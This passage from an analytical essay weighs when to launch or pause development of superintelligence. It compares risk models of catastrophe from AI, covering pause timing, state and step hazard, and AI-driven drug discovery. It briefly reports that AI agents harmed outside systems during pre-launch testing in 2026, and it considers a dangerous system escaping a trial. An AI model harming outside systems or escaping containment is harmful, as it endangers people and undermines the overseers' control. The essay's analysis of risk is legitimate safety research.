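It is a strong assumption that a rollout would keep the same shape if it were delayed. If a government holds back the first step for nine years, chips and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime, and the later steps could then come faster than originally planned. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, because the sudden advances afterwards might be riskier than steady progress.

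In one benchmark in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan assumes a fixed path, but he notes that the assumption fails when computing power grows. He also shows how a laboratory could keep to the path on purpose. In his scenario, computing power doubles every six months and the laboratory normally uses half of it to make AI more capable. If the laboratory starts a year late, it can follow its original path exactly by using an eighth. But it would have to leave the rest to safety research or customers, even though it could use that computing power to catch up.

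The equation still works if the rollout's shape changes predictably with the start date, because W(d) can include the change. But W′(d) would then combine the effects of better safety research and a more abrupt takeoff, rather than measuring only the safety gained by waiting. If the effect of the more abrupt takeoff were large enough, waiting would make the rollout worse.

Fixing the shape of the rollout also means that any delay must come before the first step, so there can be no pause in the middle. The equivalence with a single launch therefore supports Bostrom's condition for the best date but not his advice to slow down near the end. Choosing the date of the second step separately would be a different problem.

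Treating the rollout as one launch also works only if safety progress lowers all the later risks in the same proportion. In the example, a year's delay cut both risks by a tenth. Suppose instead that researchers can study the dangers of the second system only once they have the first. They would have five years to work on the second step no matter when the rollout began, so its risk would stay at 35.4 per cent. A long delay would make only the first step safer. The best start would be about ten months away, with a total risk of 47 per cent, and the single-launch date would be wrong by more than eight years.

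Gan makes the same assumption in his main model, where knowledge gained from an early system protects people equally well against every later one. When he relaxes it, even focusing on the starting delay can be a mistake. He considers a year-long safety pause during an 18-month takeoff. If all knowledge carries over, the pause does the most good at the beginning. If half the knowledge is lost, and research on the strongest systems is three times as productive as research on the first, the best time to pause is about nine months in. As Gan acknowledges, these figures rest on other people's guesses about AI risk. Nobody has measured how well safety knowledge carries over.

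Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers have an AGI system to study, and that burst would fit this condition badly. If he is right, progress depends on which systems exist as well as on how many years have passed, so delaying the first step could simply postpone the best period for safety research.

Finally, somebody has to decide when to start a gradual rollout, just as with a single launch. If several companies or countries are racing, one that waits may gain nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the option to delay has no value as a hedge when ruin is equally likely whoever moves first.

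Binder's formula shows how the choosers could disagree even if they all had the same information. A government that put its own risk of destruction at 1 per cent a year, perhaps because it feared a nuclear war, would accept a risk of nearly 9 per cent from superintelligence, even though the threshold for humanity as a whole was below 1 per cent. If safety research brought the risk down to 8 per cent, this government could decide to go ahead, although humanity would do better to wait.

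It must also still be possible to choose when the rollout starts. Chatbots are already in wide use, so in one sense it began years ago. If these systems barely affect death rates or the risk of catastrophe, we can leave them out of the derivation and count from the first system that has a significant effect. But somebody would have to recognise that system before it came out and persuade everyone else who could build it to wait.

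## What changes if benefits arrive before the greatest danger?

The two-step rollout began with an AI system that halved the death rate five years before superintelligence arrived. On a fixed timetable, people benefited from the lower death rate but couldn't change when superintelligence came. If they can reschedule or cancel the second step, their longer lives give them a reason to be more patient.

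### A longer wait

In Bostrom's basic model, with research lowering the risk of catastrophe by a tenth each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to 18.6 per cent. Suppose that weaker AI has already cut mortality from 1/40 to 1/80 a year. Half as many people then die during each year of waiting, but the launch becomes safer at the same rate. Waiting now remains worthwhile until the risk falls to 10.0 per cent. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best wait grows from 9.4 years to 15.3.

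If weaker AI cut mortality to 1/1400, the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the threshold would be zero, because superintelligence could no longer add to anyone's life expectancy. This calculation counts only undiscounted years of life, and superintelligence might still make those years better. If it made every year twice as good, the threshold would be about a third of 1 per cent, and people who started from a 50 per cent risk would launch after about 47 years.

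Weaker AI might also raise living standards without saving any lives. This barely matters if people value distant years as much as near ones, because the prospect of living for 1,400 years far outweighs everything else, but it matters more if they discount the future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent and a starting risk of 50 per cent, Bostrom gets a best wait of 6.7 years if life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life before it, and 11.3 years if it would be equally good. Weaker AI that made life today as good as life after superintelligence would therefore justify waiting more than four years longer.

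However, halving mortality is a very large improvement, and in these models it adds 40 years to the average living person's life expectancy. A gain of four years would be impressive by ordinary medical standards, but it would only lower the threshold to 17.2 per cent and postpone the launch by about nine months.

### Moving the second step

On the best fixed timetable for the two-step rollout, superintelligence arrives 14.5 years from now with a risk of 13 per cent. But mortality is only 1/80 by then, so if people can time the second step separately, they should delay it by about two and a half years, to year 17, when research will have lowered the risk to 10 per cent.

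If people can also choose when the first step happens, they should bring it forward from 9.5 years to about six. On the fixed timetable, introducing the medical system earlier also meant an earlier and more dangerous superintelligence. When the two dates can be set separately, people can get the cures sooner and wait about eleven years between the steps instead of five.

This resembles Bostrom's advice to hurry at first and slow down near the end, which a rollout with a fixed shape could not support. But people here hurry towards a medical system instead of AGI, as he advises. Rescheduling both steps raises expected life from 848 years to about 858, so someone who kept to the fixed timetable would lose little.

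### Stopping halfway

With other numbers, treating the rollout as a single launch can lead to a much worse mistake. Suppose that step one carries a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone and otherwise gives people 700 years of life on average. Step two carries a 55 per cent risk and otherwise raises that average to 1,400. Humanity's chance of surviving both steps is 0.9 × 0.45, or 40.5 per cent, so taking both at once gives 567 expected years of life.

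Someone who saw only a single launch with a 59.5 per cent risk would compare those 567 years with the 40 that people can expect without it, and would go ahead. But stopping after step one gives 0.9 × 700, or 630 years, so the second step makes people worse off. This loss doesn't show up in the single-launch comparison because the gain from the first step is much larger.

The stop can be temporary. If research keeps lowering the risk by a tenth each year, people with 700 years to live can reasonably wait about 42 years, until the risk of step two is below 0.7 per cent. The table compares the options, assuming that research lowers the combined risk of the single launch at the same rate.

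| Choice | Expected years of life |
|---|---|
| Take neither step | 40 |
| Take both steps now | 567 |
| Take step one now and stop for good | 630 |
| Take both steps together at the best date, in 11 years | about 875 |
| Take step one now and step two in 42 years | about 1,215 |

The example depends on the first step bringing very large benefits. People who can expect 700 years should prefer a permanent halt to an immediate second step only if the risk is above 50 per cent. If the first step merely halved mortality and gave them 80 years, the risk would have to be above 94 per cent. A permanent halt is therefore attractive mainly if weaker AI comes close to ending death from ageing, while much smaller benefits can justify a delay.

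The result also depends on counting every year as equally good. If life after step two were twice as good as life after step one, taking both steps at once would be worth the equivalent of 1,134 years, which is far better than stopping permanently.

### Bostrom's own test

Bostrom examined what happens if mortality changes before the launch. He used his fuller model, in which people discount the future, value extra years less as they gain more of them, and can pause after AGI becomes available. In one scenario, AGI is available now. Safety research lowers the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the five years after that, and then 2 per cent. The table gives the best pause under several assumptions about mortality. The discount rate is 3 per cent except in the fourth column, where it is 1.5 per cent.

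| Risk when AGI becomes available | Mortality stays at 1/40 | Mortality falls to 1/1400 | Mortality falls to 1/1400, lower discount rate | Mortality doubles to 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |

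Bostrom describes the pauses at a 3 per cent discount rate as longer, "but not dramatically so". That seems too mild for the lower rows, where the pause grows by five years in one case and nearly twelve in the other. But it fits the upper rows, and it may seem surprising that ending almost all ordinary deaths does not lengthen the pause more.

Discounting explains part of this. With a yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, each year of waiting loses 5.5 per cent of future value. When deaths nearly stop, the discount rate remains, so the loss falls only to about 3.1 per cent. The rest comes from the pattern of safety progress. Several pauses last exactly 1.3 or 6.3 years because research slows at those points, and a moderate change in mortality often isn't enough to justify waiting into the slower period.

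Bostrom also notes that an expected improvement can affect the launch date before it happens. Suppose people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years. Launching in 50 years might then make sense, because they would face five years of danger at the old rate and 45 at about a tenth of it, equivalent to less than ten years at today's rate.

He still thinks that if mortality changes dramatically around the arrival of AGI, it is more likely to rise than fall, given the dangers of weaker systems and the slow spread of new treatments. Most deaths are from ageing and other medical problems, so AI's non-medical benefits would not quickly prevent many of them. In the comments on LessWrong, he added that longevity medicine had so far progressed slowly, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and that expensive treatments might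 not reach enough people to change global death rates.

### The missing probability

The LessWrong commenter DaystarEld objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely life extension is without superintelligence. He points out that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but treats this possibility as a side calculation, even though Bostrom says it could push the launch back considerably. Most of the results therefore in effect assume that its probability is close to zero. DaystarEld wants probabilities for the next 20, 30 and 40 years. He thinks that without them the paper mostly represents someone over 60 with cancer, rather than everyone now alive. Bostrom replied but gave no numbers.

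The objection is fair, but how much it matters depends on when the breakthrough would come. In one version of the basic model, the starting risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. If everyone knows the date on which mortality will halve, waiting for it is better than launching after 9.4 years only if it is less than about 12 years away. Even a treatment that cut mortality to 1/1400 would have to arrive within about 18 years for waiting to be better. If it came later, too many people would die waiting when an earlier launch could have saved most of them.

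The result is very different if superintelligence is more dangerous and research progresses more slowly. With a starting risk of 80 per cent that falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait in the basic model is 14.3 years, and launching then still carries a risk of about 69 per cent. People would do better to wait for the treatment that cut mortality to 1/1400, even if it were 60 years away. DaystarEld's missing probabilities therefore matter most to people who are pessimistic about AI safety.

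### How quickly AI reaches patients

The more optimistic case depends on whether AI could transform medicine within the next decade or two. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI speeds up the early stages of drug development considerably, but the later stages much less.

The clearest example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to find the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule, according to the company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that getting from that protein to a candidate ready for preclinical work took 18 months, compared with three to four years by traditional methods.

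The drug then had to go through trials like any other. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that in a study of 71 patients, those on one of the doses could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. The result is promising, but the trial was small and short. The first patient in the final-stage trial received a dose in September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of this stage, "under favorable conditions". This stage alone would take longer than the time AI saved at the beginning.

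No drug discovered by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, though the agency was due to decide on one, zasocitinib, in early 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts is contested, because its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation and there is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered. For drugs in general, the tracker puts typical success rates at about 70 per cent in the first phase of trials, 33 per cent in the second and 25 to 30 per cent in the third, so only 6 or 7 per cent of the drugs that enter trials get through all three.

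AI may improve those odds. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45 per cent of drugs from companies built around AI advance past the second phase, compared with 29 per cent across the industry. The data are limited, and these companies may have chosen easier targets. Even if the advantage is real, more than half of their drugs still fail in that phase.

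Development can go much faster. In September 2026, China's drug regulator conditionally approved Mprosevir, a treatment for mild to moderate COVID-19. Its developers took three and a half years to get from discovering the candidate to finishing clinical trials, according to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*. An AI model had narrowed more than 100 promising molecules to nine within days.

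COVID-19 is a favourable case, however, because most patients recover or get worse within weeks, so researchers soon learn whether a drug works. A trial of an anti-ageing drug would take far longer to show that it reduced deaths. Researchers could look for earlier signs instead. Insilico Medicine says that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "clocks", which estimate how far a body has aged. But nobody knows whether patients with better readings will live longer, and a regulator would have good reason to ask for evidence that they do.

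None of these drugs comes close to halving mortality. Someone saved from lung fibrosis can still die of cancer or heart disease, so adding 40 years to average life expectancy would require treating many diseases at once or treating ageing itself. On present evidence, Bostrom is right to doubt that this will happen quickly. That justifies assigning it a low probability over the next decade, but not leaving it out, especially since more capable AI might speed up the stages that are slow today.

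### Can people have the cures without the danger?

All of this assumes that people can get the early benefits from systems much less dangerous than superintelligence. The LessWrong commenter who accused Bostrom of a false dichotomy thinks these benefits do not require the autonomy and generality that people usually associate with AGI. Some of the benefits could also reduce the danger, because people with better tools for reasoning would be less likely to take a badly judged gamble.

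The development of Rentosertib and Mprosevir offers some support for this. AI proposed a biological target, designed a molecule or sorted through a list of candidates, and people ran the trials. None of this required an AI that could pursue its own plans.

However, these narrow tools mostly help with a part of drug development that is no longer the slowest. To shorten the rest, AI would probably have to predict a drug's effects in the human body so reliably that regulators could accept much smaller trials. A system that understood biology that well might still be unable to seize control of anything, but it could help a malicious person design a pathogen. Developers may therefore find it easier to provide the medical benefits without risking loss of control of AI than without risking misuse.

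An AI scientist general enough to run a whole medical research programme, from choosing the questions to analysing the results, could probably do much of the same work in AI research. Using it would then bring the second step closer, and the gap between the steps might be shorter than the eleven years that would suit people best.

Most of the danger may instead lie in the system that produces the first great benefits. Suppose the risks in the two-step rollout were swapped, so that the medical system carried a 60 per cent risk today and the later step to superintelligence only 20 per cent. By the time the medical system was safe enough to use, the second step would be safe enough to take immediately. The best plan would be to take both steps on the same day, about 13 years from now, so it would be correct to model them as a single launch.

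## What changes if danger builds up over time?

In the two-step rollout, each system could kill everyone only at the moment it came out. Once the medical system had arrived safely, people could run it for eleven years without adding any danger while they prepared for the second step.

Suppose instead that the medical system carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe for every year it stays in use. This nearly cancels the benefit of the halved death rate, because people now face a 1.25 per cent yearly chance of ordinary death plus a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with a 2.5 per cent chance of death before AI. If superintelligence would end the danger from the medical system, people should take the second step once the risk of that step has fallen to 17 per cent, instead of waiting for it to reach 10 per cent. The first step still comes in year six, but the second moves from year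 17 to year 12.

In a single-launch model, AI cannot hurt anyone before the launch, so waiting always makes AI safer, and the reasons to hurry come from something other than the danger from AI. In a gradual rollout, people may already be living with a dangerous system while they wait.

### State hazard and step hazard

The distinction between state hazard and step hazard comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). State hazard is the danger of being in a certain condition, so it grows with the time spent there. Step hazard is the danger of moving from one condition to another, and it depends on the move rather than the time it takes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares state hazard to the cold and thin air near the summit of a high mountain, and step hazard to the chance of falling on each stretch of the route. A climber who takes twice as many days over the same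 route is exposed to the cold and thin air for twice as long, but is no more likely to fall.

Single-launch models treat all the danger from AI as one step. Their state hazards come from other sources, such as nuclear war in Binder's model and ordinary disease in Bostrom's.

Other technologies might also involve dangerous steps. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) lists synthetic biology, nanotechnology and autonomous weapons, and argues that a well-behaved superintelligence could help humanity through all of them, which is a reason to build it first. Using estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, it puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at 10 per cent from AI and about 8 per cent from other human-made dangers combined, including engineered pandemics.

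The argument is sound, but with these numbers it gives little reason to hurry. An 8 per cent risk spread evenly over a hundred years is 0.08 percentage points a year. If safety research lowered a 10 per cent AI risk by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting would cut that risk by one percentage point, more than ten times the risk it added.

### One formula for both dangers

Gan's model, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts both kinds of danger from AI into one expression. The hazard at time *t*, meaning the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now if it has not happened yet, is

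λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·exp(−S)

- F is the capability of the best system. It runs from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- dF/dt is the pace, the amount of capability gained per month.
- h(F) is the state hazard, the monthly danger of operating a system of capability F before anyone has done any safety research.
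- k(F) is the step hazard, the danger per unit of capability gained. Multiplying it by the pace turns it into a danger per month.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard.

A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe from a cumulative hazard H is 1 − exp(−H), which in this case is about 11 per cent.

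To see what speed does, leave out safety knowledge for a moment. Write t′(F) for the number of months the developer spends per unit of capability, which is one divided by the pace. Adding up the hazard over capability levels instead of months gives

H = ∫ h(F)·t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

The first integral is the state hazard, which grows as the developer slows down. The second is the step hazard, which doesn't depend on the pace because the pace cancels out. So without safety research, slowing down makes a catastrophe more likely.

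Safety research can reverse this. In the invented example below, a takeoff has a state hazard of 0.02 a month and a total step hazard of 0.2, spread evenly. The table gives the probability of catastrophe for a takeoff lasting one year or two.

| Monthly fall in hazard from safety research | 12-month takeoff | 24-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 49% |
| 9.5% | 23% | 23% |
| 18% | 15% | 13% |

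If research progresses at 9.5 per cent a month, the extra year makes almost no difference. Slowing down helps here only if research progresses faster than that, and even at 18 per cent a month it helps only a little, because people live through the early months before they have learned much.

A single launch is the special case of the formula in which h is zero and all of the step hazard is at one level of capability. The total hazard is that step's hazard multiplied by exp(−S), so more research before the step makes it safer, and waiting adds no hazard. This is almost Bostrom's model, except that research lowers the probability by a constant fraction in his version and lowers the hazard in Gan's. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, halving the probability leaves 25 per cent, while halving the hazard leaves 29 per cent.

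State hazard alone does not break the equivalence between a launch and a rollout of fixed shape. A delay before the first dangerous system exists adds no state hazard from AI, and W(d), the value of the rollout, can include any hazard that builds up afterwards. The equivalence fails when people pause partway through the rollout.

### What a month's pause is worth

During a pause in development, step hazard stops but state hazard continues. Gan works out when a pause is still worthwhile using three quantities:

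- A is the cumulative hazard still ahead if development continues.
- w is the hazard of standing still, h(F)·exp(−S).
- m is the amount of safety knowledge gained per month of pause.

A short pause of δ months adds about wδ of hazard while it lasts. It also adds mδ of knowledge, which lowers all later hazard by about the fraction mδ and so saves mδA. Dividing the difference by δ gives the net saving per month of pause:

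mA − w

If this is positive, a pause makes a catastrophe less likely. Gan assumes that the developer then resumes at the pace it would have kept without the pause. For a longer pause, the monthly saving is multiplied by (1 − exp(−mδ))/m instead of δ, because less hazard remains for the same research to remove as knowledge accumulates.

To put numbers on this, Gan uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group. It judges that a takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Gan also cites much lower figures. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

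At the start of this takeoff, a month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard (m = 0.086), and pausing for that month adds only 0.002 to cumulative hazard. The pause would therefore lower cumulative hazard by 0.117 overall, reducing the risk from 75 per cent to about 72.

The table follows this value through the takeoff, using Gan's formulas.

| Month of takeoff | Hazard saved by a month's learning | Hazard added by a month of standing still | Net saving |
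|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 15.9 | 0.080 | 0.082 | −0.002 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A pause starts to do harm at month 15.9. By then the existing system is so dangerous that keeping it for another month adds more hazard than a month of research removes, even though about two thirds of the total hazard still lies ahead and research could reduce it. That point would come at month 16.7 if the developer moved its capability researchers' computing power into safety during the pause, and at month 14.8 if it gave all its computing power to customers.

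The figure of 0.117 for a month's pause at the start largely restates the AI Futures Project's opinion, so it is not independent evidence that early pauses work. The group judged that a regime of outside safety assessments could cut the risk from 75 per cent to about 40. Gan treated that regime as a year-long pause at the start and set the productivity of safety research so that the pause produced the same reduction.

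The date on which pausing turns harmful also depends on Gan's assumption that state hazard supplies half of the danger at every level of capability. In his scenario the developer covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, so it spends very little time at each of those levels. State hazard can supply half of the danger there only if each week at those levels is extremely dangerous. If state hazard supplied a tenth of the danger instead, a pause would not turn harmful until a little after month 17, and if it supplied none, a pause would never raise the risk. Nobody has measured this share, although it largely determines whether a late pause is a mistake.

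Gan's calculation also leaves out ordinary deaths. Background mortality of 2.5 per cent a year is about 0.002 a month, roughly the same as the hazard of standing still at the start of the takeoff. If an ordinary death counts as much as a death in the catastrophe, we can include these deaths by subtracting another 0.002 from every row of the table. A pause then becomes harmful about a day earlier.

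If the risk of catastrophe over the takeoff is 10 per cent, research can save fewer lives, and pausing stops being worthwhile about half a month earlier. Below a risk of about 2.4 per cent, even a pause at the very start would lose more lives than it saved. For anyone who thinks the danger is anywhere near as high as the AI Futures Project believes, the decision to pause for a few months depends much less on ordinary deaths than on the danger of the systems themselves.

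### Pausing early or pausing late

Gan's basic result seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to pause late, but that result can change if later research is more productive or early knowledge stops applying. The table shows Gan's full results for a year-long pause that shifts the computing power used for capability research to safety research.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge that still applies | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
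|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Tripling the productivity of later research makes no difference on its own, because a year of intensive research at the start already removes about 89 per cent of all later hazard, provided the knowledge lasts. Better research later could remove most of the remaining hazard, but people would have gone through the earlier part of the takeoff unprotected. The best start moves to the middle of the takeoff only when both changes are made together.

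Even then, starting the pause at once gives up only about three percentage points. By contrast, if knowledge lasts and research does not improve, Gan's formula implies that waiting until month 9.2 gives up about nine points. Waiting until month 17 would be worse still, because a year-long pause starting then would raise the risk of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 81. Someone who knew nothing about how safety research would develop would therefore do better to pause early.

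A slower takeoff gives Bostrom's view more support. When Gan stretches the takeoff to 36 months, losing half of early knowledge is enough by itself to move the best start to month 21.3, although waiting until then gains only about one percentage point over starting at once. If research productivity also triples, the best start is month 26.1 and the gain is about six points.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different assumptions about what happens during the pause. Bostrom's developer has AGI but has not yet deployed it widely. The danger comes only at launch, so waiting adds none, however long it lasts. Gan's developer keeps a powerful system in operation throughout the pause. If the developer could withdraw its newest system and keep serving customers with an older, safer one, w would be smaller and a late pause would look better.

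Bostrom recognises this danger outside his launch models. His list of ways a pause could backfire includes keeping the world exposed for longer to existing AI, when more advanced AI might have helped protect people.

But keeping a system away from the public does not reduce w to zero. In 2026, AI agents harmed outside systems while companies were still testing the agents before launch, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Bostrom counts on experiments on the actual system for rapid safety progress, and these experiments also give it opportunities to do damage. The incidents are little help in estimating how large the state hazard of a much stronger system would be, but they are evidence against a model in which a system is harmless until launch.

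The two papers also differ on when the danger ends. Gan's main scenario counts danger only until AI dominates top human experts, assuming that such a system, if still under control, could help make its successors safe. If the danger continues after that, knowledge gained near the end protects people for much longer, so late delay becomes more valuable.

Part of the conflict may only be about the word "late". Gan's takeoff starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, which some people would call AGI or close to it. A pause at that moment is early in Gan's scenario but could come just when Bostrom recommends one. Both also expect research to go well around then, at 8.3 per cent a month for Gan and about 9.5 per cent a month in the first few months of Bostrom's burst. Their real disagreement would be over a developer that reached month 16 with a nearly superhuman system in daily use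 and only then decided to stop.

### If safety research achieves little

One of the slowdowns Gan studies puts a quarter of a developer's computing power into safety research and limits capability research to 7.7 per cent, which stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If the safety research provides no protection, this slowdown raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people are exposed to each dangerous system for longer. If the research is as productive as in his main scenario, the slowdown lowers the risk by 58.6 points.

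A slowdown can be a good bet even for someone who doubts that the research will work, because the potential gain is much larger than the potential loss. This particular slowdown would do harm only if the research were nearly worthless. Even if the research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, the slowdown still lowers the risk by about 15 percentage points.

Other ways of slowing down can increase the total risk if safety research is less productive than assumed. Suppose a regulator limits the hazard in any one month, and a developer meets the limit by advancing more slowly. When safety research is weak, the developer has to stay below the limit for a very long time, and the smaller monthly hazard can add up to a greater total risk. In Gan's scenario, the limit raises the total risk by 20 points when safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed.

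A complete pause can reduce the risk even when researchers learn nothing from it. In Gan's scenario, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a developer that resumes at full strength spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. A year-long pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, but one that begins after month 12.8 raises it.

Bostrom fears this same sudden catch-up, but it makes people safer in Gan's model because step hazard per month is proportional to speed. Moving twice as fast doubles the monthly danger but halves the number of months, leaving the total unchanged. If moving twice as fast quadrupled the monthly danger, the total step hazard would double, and rapid catch-up could easily make the pause a mistake. Such a steep increase seems plausible, since people who move quickly have less time to notice warning signs between systems.

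In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), a working paper about technology in general, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly separate risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress. Gan follows their accounting. If all risk accrued with time spent at dangerous levels of technology, moving faster would be safer. If it all accrued in proportion to progress, speed would make no difference. Slowing down could reduce the risk only if it gave people time to become safer, or if faster progress carried more risk per unit of progress.

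*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarises an earlier argument for speed by Aschenbrenner, which is of the first kind. Richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth makes a society rich enough to protect itself sooner. Faster growth may raise the yearly danger but shorten the dangerous period. A society that faces a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year for 100 years has a 63 per cent chance of suffering one. If faster growth halves the period but raises the yearly risk to 1.5 per cent, the chance falls to 53 per cent.

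Whether this applies to superintelligence depends on what makes people safer. In Aschenbrenner's account, growth pays for safety, so moving faster also brings protection sooner. In Gan's scenario, protection comes from research that takes time, and the developer uses much of its extra computing power to build stronger systems instead of doing that research. A developer that doubled its speed would therefore reach the most dangerous systems with less protection.

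### How long to run a dangerous system

All of these models are about when to move to a more powerful AI, whereas *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, is about when to stop using one. As Bostrom describes it, Jones considers a planner who chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The danger is entirely state hazard because the risk accumulates for as long as the AI runs.

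A stripped-down version of the problem shows what determines the answer. Let g be the yearly growth in consumption while the AI runs, δ the yearly risk of extinction, and v the value of a year of life as a multiple of what a person consumes in that year. Running the AI for another year makes people richer by the fraction g but puts everything they have at risk with probability δ. They should stop when

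g = δ·v

As people become richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and gain less from further consumption. Suppose the AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year with a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and v starts at 6. People should stop when v reaches 10. If every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, that happens after 40 years, when they are about 55 times richer and the cumulative risk of extinction is 33 per cent. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, it happens after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and the cumulative risk is 4.4 per cent.

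The AI is the same in both cases. Bostrom likewise reports that the best running time in Jones's model depends heavily on how quickly people lose interest in consuming more. He adds that people should accept a much larger cumulative risk if the AI also lowers mortality. This makes sense because someone who already has all the possessions they want may still want another century of life.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a danger that grows as AI enlarges the economy, rather than staying constant from year to year. How much extinction risk a planner should accept again depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, measured by a number that equals one when every doubling of consumption is worth the same. If the number is above one, the planner should tolerate very little risk, no matter how much faster the economy would grow. If it is one or lower, the planner should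 tolerate far more, and faster growth makes a substantial difference. Caring less about the future has mixed effects because it makes both later extinction and later wealth matter less.

Jones's problem also differs from a launch because his planner can use the AI for a few decades, then switch it off and keep the wealth without further danger. In Bostrom's model, nobody has a reason to switch the AI off after the launch, because the danger has passed.

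### Danger after the last step

A superintelligence that launches peacefully might still become dangerous later, perhaps because people change it or give it more power. A single-launch model can allow for this by reducing how long people expect to live after a successful launch, but the effect on the launch date depends heavily on what lowers the later danger.

In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk at launch starts at 50 per cent and research lowers it by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years when there is no later danger. The table gives the best wait when a continuing hazard of catastrophe follows the launch, under three assumptions about that hazard. In each case, the hazard would be 1 per cent a year if the launch happened today.

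| What happens to the later hazard | Best wait before launch |
|---|---|
| It falls by a tenth each year, before and after the launch | About 10.5 years |
| It stays at 1% a year whatever anyone does | 14.4 years |
| It falls by a tenth each year until the launch, then stays where it is | About 37 years |

In the last case, any fault that remains at launch threatens people for the rest of their very long lives, so they should wait until the system is almost perfectly safe. If they can keep repairing it after launch, the later danger soon fades and they need to wait only about one extra year. The same 1 per cent hazard can therefore justify a delay of one year or nearly three decades, depending on whether people can make a superintelligence safer while it is in use.

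## Does a gradual rollout let society learn and turn back?

People can repair a superintelligence while it is in use only if they notice what is wrong and can still act. In the two-step rollout and in Gan's takeoff, everyone knows the risks from the start, so there is nothing to notice. Real people would know far less, and a gradual rollout seems to suit them well because they could release a weak system, see what happens, and only then decide about the next one.

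A gradual rollout helps only if people learn something about the later systems from the early ones and can act on it.

### What a trial is worth

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Suppose a new AI system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and nobody can tell which. Releasing it everywhere gives people 1,400 more years of life on average if it is safe, but kills everyone if it is dangerous. Researchers could make a dangerous system safe within ten years, but about a fifth of the people now alive would die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

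People could also try the system in one city first, which would reveal whether it is dangerous. But a dangerous system has a 4 per cent chance of escaping from the city and killing everyone.

| Plan | Expected years of life |
|---|---|
| Release the system everywhere now | 700 |
| Wait ten years without a trial | 1,099 |
| Run the trial, then wait ten years whatever it shows | 1,077 |
| Run the trial, then release the system if it is safe and wait if it is not | 1,228 |

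The last plan is the best because people wait only when they need to. It would still be the best even if a dangerous system had a 25 per cent chance of escaping from the trial. But the trial is useful only if its result can change the next decision. A government that had already decided to wait ten years would lose 22 years of expected life per person by running the trial, because it would take the risk without using the result. A company that had already decided to release the system everywhere would gain nothing from it. If nobody could remove the system from the city after the trial, people would find out about the danger too late.

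Waiting is not fully reversible either. People who die during the ten years cannot benefit from the release, and Bostrom warns that a moratorium meant to be brief could become permanent.

### Launching on evidence

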